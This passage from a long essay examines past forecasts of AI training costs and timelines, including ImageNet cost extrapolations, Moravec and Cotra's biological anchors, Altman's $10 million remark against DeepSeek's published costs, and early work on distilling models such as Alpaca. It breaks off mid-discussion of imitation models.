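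The next improvements cost far less than the curve implied. Noisy Student trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which would have cost around $290,000 at the list price of the time, about $2 per chip-hour. The next record holder, Meta Pseudo Labels, trained for eleven days on a system of the same size, for about $540,000, and lowered the error to 9.8%. These prices cover one training run, without research or failed attempts. An exponent of 9 implies that this step would take four times as much compute, and an exponent of 14 more than nine times as much, but it took only 1.8 times as much. In 2022 a model called CoCa reached 9.0%, and the revised paper puts the compute for that level of error at about $1 million, the same order of magnitude as the 2020 estimate for 11.5%.

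Then progress slowed. Later records took off at most another point or two, and no published model seems to have reached 5% by 2025.

Wrong labels are probably a bigger obstacle to reaching 5% error than cost. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, the photographs on which researchers test their models. A model that identified every object correctly would have an error of about 6%, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. It could only get to 5% by learning to repeat some of the labelers' mistakes. A power law has no such floor, so it predicts that more compute will reduce the error from 6% to 5%, even though much of that reduction may have nothing to do with recognizing objects. The problem is worse for the 1% target, so the estimated cost of $10²⁰ has no useful meaning.

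This makes the forecast hard to score. The forecast was that deep learning would not reach these targets "along current trends" and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept slower progress. On ImageNet, methods improved for two years and then progress slowed, but a forecast that allows for both outcomes would have been difficult to refute. The specific claim that a 5% error rate would cost about $100 billion was never tested, since nobody is known to have spent even $1 billion on the attempt. The same team reduced the figure a hundredfold within two years, so it should not be quoted as their considered estimate.

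There is also little sign that researchers improved efficiency because of the warning. The compute needed to match AlexNet had already been falling since 2012, and companies that spend millions on training have reason to economize anyway.

### Whether deep learning became unaffordable

"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" (2021) also made the wider claim that the cost of compute would soon hold back deep learning in many fields, and gave examples of projects where it already had. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had avoided trying several designs for one component of its StarCraft II system because training was too expensive. OpenAI had discovered a mistake in its work on GPT-3 but did not fix it because it could not justify the cost of another training run. A large European supermarket chain had dropped a system that predicted sales much better than its old one because executives thought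 it would cost too much to train and run.

These cases show that cost was shaping decisions, but spending was not near its limit. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, the price of the compute for a final training run grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. The largest developers went on to spend far more, in Anthropic's case tens of billions of dollars a year. Thompson and colleagues were right that better performance at the frontier would keep getting more expensive, but wrong that the expense would soon become prohibitive for the field as a whole. It did become prohibitive for most organizations in the field.

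They also misjudged what a large training run would produce. They projected the cost of each task separately, and nobody would pay $1 billion to remove a few mistakes from an image classifier. They considered a single system that could learn from varied data and serve many purposes, but thought it was a long way off because image models did noticeably worse on even slightly unfamiliar photographs. GPT-3 could already perform new language tasks without retraining. A company that trains such a model can spread the cost over all its uses and customers, so it can afford a training run that better results on a single benchmark would not justify.

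## Forecasts that waited for enough affordable compute

Thompson and colleagues extrapolated costs to show where progress would stall. Other forecasters have used similar arithmetic to predict when AI will reach human level. They estimate how much compute that would take, then find the first year somebody could afford it. Such a forecast is also a claim about cost, because it implies that nobody will be able to afford that compute sooner.

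### Moravec's brain-sized computers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traces them to the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. He thought the field needed faster hardware, while his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

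In the mid-1980s Moravec compared the human retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job. He concluded that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion would take a computer a billion operations per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10 trillion for the whole brain. AI researchers then had workstations that performed a million operations per second and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Moravec had earlier found that transistors became 100 times cheaper every decade. At that rate, closing the ten-million-fold gap would take 35 years, and he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to 100 trillion, but computing costs had begun to fall faster, so he expected a $1,000 machine to get there by about 2030. He cared about the date because, as he argued in *When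 will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

The earlier date of 2010 is for supercomputers. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attributes it to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and says Moravec concluded that strong AI would appear at about the same time. Moravec's own account of the book gives only the date for cheap machines, but it also describes his earlier hopes for large ones. In 1974, when he put the requirement at a trillion operations per second, he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could reach it in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he expected a supercomputer to have enough power in about 20 years, if people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories worked on their own supercomputers.

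The supercomputers arrived well before 2010. Several exceeded 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Human-level AI did not follow, partly because nobody knew what program to run. Moravec's estimate also covered only the compute needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken the Virginia Tech machine nearly a thousand years.

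### The biological anchors report

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would become transformative, meaning that its effect would be at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. For each year, her model compares the compute that one training run would need with the compute that the richest developer could afford.

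Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and called them anchors. The lowest, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. At Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²³ operations. GPT-3 had already used more than that without coming close to an adult's abilities, so this simple version was too low. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest anchor is the computation performed by all animal brains since nervous systems evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

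Between these extremes, Cotra imagined a neural network of roughly brain-like size and estimated its training compute as

compute = F × H × D.

F is the compute that the network uses per second of experience. D is the number of examples it needs, which grows with its number of parameters to the power of 0.8. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to measure whether the network did well. With F at 10¹⁶ FLOP (ten times a common estimate for the brain) and D at 22 trillion (the report's median), a horizon of one second gives 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, an hour gives 8 × 10³² and a year gives 7 × 10³⁶. One second is about right for a language model that predicts the next word. Cotra used short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors, and added another based on the size of the human genome. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10%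 for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

To estimate how much compute would be affordable, Cotra extrapolated three trends. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and this amount would double every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of US economic output.

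Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. She gave it about a 15% chance by 2036 and never claimed it was impossible before 2050, but others used her 2052 median to argue that powerful AI was still decades off.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

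Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%. Her most important reason was a lower bar for what a transformative system must do, not a change in prices. She had assumed that it would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but she now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could build the rest. For example, if AI makes people ten times faster, developing an AI scientist takes them one year instead of ten.

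This lower bar also reduced the compute required. Cotra had chosen long horizons mainly because she thought the system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. An AI that writes and tests machine learning code probably doesn't need that efficiency, so she gave more weight to scaling up language models. She also noted that progress in deep learning had not stalled, that some benchmarks had fallen sooner than forecasters expected, and that lucrative products would attract more money for research. She made a smaller update in the other direction because new results on language models indicated that D grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a brain-sized network would need more data than she had assumed.

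One commenter objected that compute limits much of AI research more than labor does, since many record results come from running known methods with a great deal of compute. Automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run. If that is right, the cost of compute will still slow progress even after automated researchers become cheap.

### How the inputs compare with later measurements

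| Input | Assumed in 2020 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in compute needed, through better algorithms | 1.3-fold a year | about 3-fold a year |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year |
| FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ | nearly 10¹⁸ |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Growth in spending on training | 1.4-fold a year after 2025 | about 2.5-fold a year |

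Cotra's projected trend in hardware prices held up well, but her starting price for computation was almost ten times too high. She had used the rental price of a chip that was about to become obsolete, ignored the discounts that large customers get, and assumed that developers would use less of their chips' capacity than they did.

Spending is harder to judge. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for a model that OpenAI released in early 2025, less than half of what Cotra expected for that year. But OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024, so it could have paid for a much larger run, and spending has been growing faster than the rate Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

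Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but can improve a transformative model only indirectly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold per year is below the lowest estimate that Tadepalli pooled, which was 1.5-fold.

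Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and progress is faster on harder tasks. This agrees with what Erdil and Besiroglu found for image recognition. However, the choice of task accounts for only part of the error, because Cotra also lowered Hernandez and Brown's rate from its original 1.7-fold a year.

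Nobody can judge the anchors' accuracy until somebody trains a transformative model. The retrospective tries to judge them already, using measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It argues that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, so a horizon of seconds can't be what human-level AI requires. This confuses the length of task a finished model can complete, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Models that mostly learned by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people hours, so the measurements fit her later view that short horizons may be enough.

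### What a measured rate does to the date

The retrospective puts the gap that the forecast had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. Crox gives the growth in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in the original version of a successor model, by Tom Davidson, as about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra's inputs imply nearly the same after 2025. With a constant rate, the crossing takes

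12 / log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 30 years,

which leads from 2020 to 2050, close to Cotra's median. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, the total rate becomes 2.5 × 3.0/1.3 ≈ 5.8. The same gap then takes 16 years, and the date moves to 2036. This one correction removes 14 years, more than Cotra's whole revision in 2022. Correcting the price of compute in 2020 as well takes off about one more year.

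The date is still sensitive to the same input. Tadepalli's slowest rate gives 2046, and his fastest, 7.5-fold a year, gives 2030. The retrospective also uses measured growth for spending and hardware, which brings total growth to 10.7-fold a year and would close the gap by about 2032. That date assumes constant growth, but Crox expects spending to slow after about 2030, when the next data centers would cost hundreds of billions of dollars each.

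Crox ran a fuller calculation with Davidson's model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research. The model originally predicted that AI could do all economically useful tasks by about 2040. Epoch AI's measurements of growth moved the date to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and the two changes together moved the date to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth and a range of scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030. The retrospective attributes this date to Epoch AI's numbers alone, but much of the shift comes from the lower compute requirement. That requirement depends on Crox's guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is hardly better supported than the biological anchors.

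### Whether the method could have worked

Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had argued in 2021 that no correction of this kind would fix the method. The date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available compute, but know almost nothing about how much is needed. They can't infer it from the brain's compute, because brains and computers are efficient at different things. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and make up for it by working in parallel, so a fast chip might do the same job with far fewer operations. Yudkowsky also expected people to find a better approach long before they could afford the brute-force one, and thought Cotra's dates were too late.

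Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI the way the model describes and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. He used the report to set limits on reasonable opinion. He thought even absurdly large training runs should be affordable by 2060, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and he put the chance that it would at 50%. For 2036, he found anything from 10% to 50% defensible.

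The 2060 limit deserves more trust than the 2036 limit. If algorithmic progress is underestimated, the argument that compute will be plentiful by 2060 still holds, since faster progress only brings the date forward, but the argument that AI is unlikely to arrive before 2036 does not. Karnofsky allowed for unexpected breakthroughs, but the model's low probability for early dates depended on the input that Cotra had studied least.

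Yudkowsky was right that ignorance of one factor could ruin the forecast, and his expectation of earlier dates looks better than Cotra's median. But the new approach he expected has not replaced deep learning. Progress has mostly come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and replacing one guessed number in her model with a measured one brings it much closer to current forecasts. The retrospective quotes a more useful criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for the improvement of algorithms and hardware. A range wide enough to include a 3-fold annual improvement would have given early dates a much higher probability.

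### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, still uses effective compute in its forecasts, but it no longer bases the required amount on biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes basing it instead on how much AI speeds up programmers, or on AI companies' revenue.

In November 2026 the group forecast much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a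 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is a METR study of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their earlier model, the probability of this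 was less than 4%.

If AI speeds up AI research, the date a capability arrives depends less on when compute becomes cheap and more on how much researchers can do with the compute they have. Algorithmic efficiency therefore matters as much as it did in Cotra's model. Tadepalli simulated AI progress with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of runs. That share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

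The November update is also a forecast, and the group's dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario on the measures they could quantify, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

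## The claim that $10 million could not build a competitive language model

In June 2023 an investor in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what a small team could build with $10 million. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI. Eighteen months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong language model and said that training it cost $5.6 million. People on social media then ridiculed Altman's reply as a failed prediction.

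### What Altman said

Altman was speaking on June 7 at an event held by the Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023). The investor was Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president. He asked whether three very good engineers with $10 million, not $100 million, "could build something truly substantial", according to *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He said that such teams shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

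Altman did not quite answer the question. It was about building "something truly substantial," which is a fixed, if vague, capability, whereas competing with OpenAI means keeping up with the frontier.

The difference soon got lost. CP Gurnani, the head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, took the remark as a verdict on Indian companies and announced on Twitter that he accepted the challenge. Dixit (2023), in *'Taken out of context'*, wrote that Anandan had asked whether India could develop a tool like ChatGPT. According to NDTV (2023), Altman replied to Gurnani that the question had been about "competing with us with $10 million", which he really did think was "not going to work". He added that it was the wrong question, and that Indian start-ups should ask what new things they could contribute. His clarification limits the claim to the frontier, but it also misstates Anandan's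 question, which was not about competing.

Altman said in 2023 that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News. If that describes GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, training it cost more than ten times the $10 million budget. The cost of training a model to a fixed standard had been falling 3- to 4-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold drop takes about 1.7 to 2.1 years. A $10 million training run should therefore have matched GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, between late 2024 and the spring of 2025, or somewhat later if GPT-4 cost well above $100 million.

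### What the published prices cover

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, had spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, a month before Altman's remark. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and published the model's costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text in just under two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export controls.

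On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had made by training V3 further. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of this extra training until that September, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | H800 hours | Price at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: adaptation to long texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
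| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: trial version (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final version | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Some news reports gave $294,000 as the cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds the roughly $6 million spent on the base model that R1 was built on.

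Many people doubted the V3 figure, but it stands up to a check. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the same rule as for GPT-2, its main training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI calculated that the chips needed to run at only 23% of their top speed to do this in the reported time. It concluded that the figure was, if anything, high for a model of this design. V3 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3 but cost not much more than GPT-3's $4.6 million.

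Estimates of R1's cost were less reliable. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the January paper because it would reveal how many chips the company had. In *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) they wrote that creating the training examples alone must have taken a lot of compute. By DeepSeek's later account, creating them took 5,000 chip-hours, worth $10,000, and the two main runs needed 512 chips for less than twelve days. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million for the extra training, which was more than three times too high. It came that close partly by luck, because two larger errors largely canceled out. It assumed that R1-Zero had written about 100 times as many practice answers as it did, but also that each answer took about a twentieth of the actual chip time.

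Both totals leave out a great deal. DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, and V3 was trained on answers from an early internal version of R1, which must have cost money to develop. The $294,000 for R1 excludes the engineers' earlier experiments with a smaller model on other chips. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers.

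### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving probably came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" language model, every parameter helps to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them belong to small sub-networks, called experts, that process only some of the tokens. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks the 8 experts out of 256 that best suit the token, and one more expert processes every token. Each token uses only 37 billion parameters, so it takes about an eighteenth of the compute that a dense model of the same size would need.

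A dense model that large would presumably also perform better, so the real saving is smaller than 18-fold. Meta's dense Llama 3 70B is a fairer comparison. According to Epoch AI, it took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks.

Mixture of experts also creates extra work. The experts are on different chips, which must constantly exchange data, and if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the other chips sit mostly idle. DeepSeek's software therefore lowers an expert's score slightly when it receives too many tokens and raises it when it receives too few. It also lets the chips calculate while data moves between them.

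DeepSeek also saved money by doing much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Chips can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast and store them in half the memory. With less precision, rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek used more precise numbers for some steps.

The third technique compresses what a model keeps in memory while it writes. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version and reconstruct the rest when needed, which cuts this memory by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues. The compression mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run, but it also helps in training a reasoning model, which has to write millions of practice answers.

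R1's training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final result with the known solution, and for a programming problem it ran the code on test cases. Each answer received a reward r, and the training algorithm compared it with the rewards of the whole group:

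A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then made answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. The method saves money because people do not have to write example solutions, and because the group average replaces a second network, usually about as large as the first, that would estimate how good each answer is. After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics test had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

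Most of this was not new in January 2025. DeepSeek had published its memory compression method in the spring of 2024, and Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability generally falls 4-fold a year. V3 arrived about when that rate would predict, so its low price continued the trend more than it broke with it.

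### What DeepSeek spent in total

DeepSeek had far more money than Anandan's hypothetical team, which had $10 million for everything. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, two years before it founded DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They believed it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. DeepSeek had around 150 employees and reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

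These are outside estimates, and Patel and colleagues give no detailed evidence for them. High-Flyer also uses the chips for trading, and DeepSeek uses them to serve customers, so the $1.6 billion is not what V3 cost. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, DeepSeek still had $160 million worth of servers. At the implied $32,000 per chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $65 million to buy. A start-up with $10 million could only have rented them, and a single failed run could have used up its money.

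Salaries make a large difference too. Huxiu's *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026) reports that Epoch AI examined the development costs of four earlier models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49%. Guo and colleagues list 18 core contributors to R1 and well over a hundred others, far more than three engineers.

### How the models compared with OpenAI's

DeepSeek tested its models against OpenAI's on a range of benchmarks. The figures below are percentages of correct answers or solved tasks.

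| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | V3 (Dec. 2024) | o1 (Dec. 2024) | R1 (Jan. 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

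V3 beat GPT-4o on most tests, but that version of GPT-4o was seven months old. By then, OpenAI's best model on sale was o1, a reasoning model that scored far higher than V3 in science and mathematics. R1 came much closer to o1, scoring higher on five of the eleven benchmarks with results for both and lower on six. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

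When Altman spoke, OpenAI had the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, V3's answers won about 86% of comparisons against that model, as judged by a later version of GPT-4. Style can sway an AI judge, but a margin this wide is hard to explain by style alone.

### Which claim failed

If Altman meant that nobody could train a substantial model for $10 million, he was proved wrong within eighteen months. A training run that cost little more than half that amount produced a clearly better model than the one OpenAI was selling at the time.

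V3 does not show that three engineers with $10 million could have done the same. Its final run was cheap because DeepSeek had already paid for the research and owned enough chips to run experiments that failed. R1 is better evidence for Anandan's side. It was built on V3, whose parameters anyone can download, and the extra training cost $294,000 using methods that DeepSeek had published. From January 2025, a team could have started from V3, paid for a similar run, and had $9.7 million left for salaries, experiments and failures. The team would have depended on another company's base model, but Anandan had not asked whether the engineers could start from scratch.

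The claim that $10 million is not enough to compete with OpenAI at the frontier still holds. DeepSeek spent many times that amount and remained behind, by about six months according to Epoch AI. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and eleven days after R1 it released o3-mini, which scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had caught up so quickly because reasoning models were new and the first improvements cost little. They expected the gap to widen once developers spent more on this kind of training. In September 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), so the gap doesn't seem to have widened much.

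DeepSeek competed with OpenAI for users. Its daily traffic in late January 2025 was higher than Claude's or Gemini's, and R1's output cost customers about a thirtieth as much as o1's. Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that a new competitor was invigorating, though he promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. Being months behind the frontier evidently did not matter to many users. DeepSeek's popularity counts against the claim if competing includes competing for users, but it does not show that $10 million was enough, because a company with that budget could hardly have served so many people.

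### Altman's reply in 2025

Altman returned to India on February 5, 2025, and spoke with Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology. Storyboard18 reports that he again said his remark might have been taken out of context. He said it came from "a very specific time", but he still thought staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and it accounts for nearly all of V3's $5.6 million. Altman was more encouraging about small models and reasoning models, which he said were still not cheap to train but "doable". He also expected the cost of the best models to keep rising exponentially, and the economic returns to rise with it.

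This is a fair account of what had changed. R1 showed that the reasoning stage could be cheap, while pre-training at OpenAI was getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month, cost about 70 times as much as V3. However, Altman conceded more than he admitted. When he called competing on foundation models hopeless in 2023, he made no exception for reasoning models and did not mention that the cost of matching any given model would fall.

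### Cheap training runs since R1

Few later prices can be compared with DeepSeek's. Vergnes's $998 model from September 2026 is far less capable than V3. That same month, Fuli Luo, who had contributed to R1 and now leads the AI team at the electronics company Xiaomi, published progress data on the training of two new models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Flash. According to Huxiu, their reinforcement learning cost about $31,000 an hour for both models combined. At that rate, the two runs would cost as much as all of R1's extra training after nine and a half hours, and would reach $10 million after about two weeks. The total cost can't be calculated from the hourly rate alone, but reinforcement learning has clearly become much more expensive than it was for R1.

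DeepSeek's models have grown as well. DeepSeek says V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and The Decoder reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, three times as much as V3's. Pre-training alone would have cost over $10 million unless DeepSeek's price per FLOP had fallen by more than a third.

Chinese developers still seem to train models more cheaply than their foreign rivals. *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. The developers' actual costs may differ from this estimate, and a tenth of several hundred million dollars is still more than $10 million. Running a company that trains such models costs far more. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent $296.9 million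 on research and development in the first half of 2026.

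## Whether a strong model can be copied cheaply

DeepSeek paid for a large pre-training run and for the research behind it. A developer who copies an existing model can avoid much of that expense. If copying is cheap, what the first developer paid is a poor guide to what the next will pay, and any argument that relies on the first figure fails. People have argued since 2023 about how good such copies are, and the prevailing view has changed more than once.

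### How distillation works

The copier sends many questions or tasks to the strong model, called the teacher, and saves its answers and, if possible, the reasoning it wrote before each one. The copier then trains a cheaper model, the student, to predict this text token by token. This last step, called fine-tuning, needs no new technology, because the student learned to predict ordinary text the same way during pre-training.

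Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, explains in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation originally meant only training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal these probabilities, so anyone copying the model has to train on the text it produces.

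Distillation is cheap partly because fine-tuning takes far less data than pre-training, often by a factor of a thousand or more. The teacher model's outputs also replace work that people would otherwise have to do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) notes that American developers spend billions of dollars on experts in fields such as mathematics and medicine, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distills from other models because doing so is "vastly cheaper".

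The copier still needs access to the model being copied and a good base model, meaning a pre-trained model that already contains most of the knowledge the task requires. If the base model is open-weight, someone else has paid for its pre-training.

### Alpaca and the copies of ChatGPT

In March 2023 a Stanford group trained a model, *Alpaca*, to imitate OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $600 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had just released to researchers. They showed text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 tasks written by people and had it generate more in the same style, which produced 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost under $100. Neither figure includes salaries or what Meta had spent on LLaMA.

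The five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result but cautioned that the test was limited. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

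Alpaca's low price got more attention than the caveats. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, Yudkowsky saw such cheap copies as a threat to companies like OpenAI and expected more of them. More followed, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested these claims more rigorously in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

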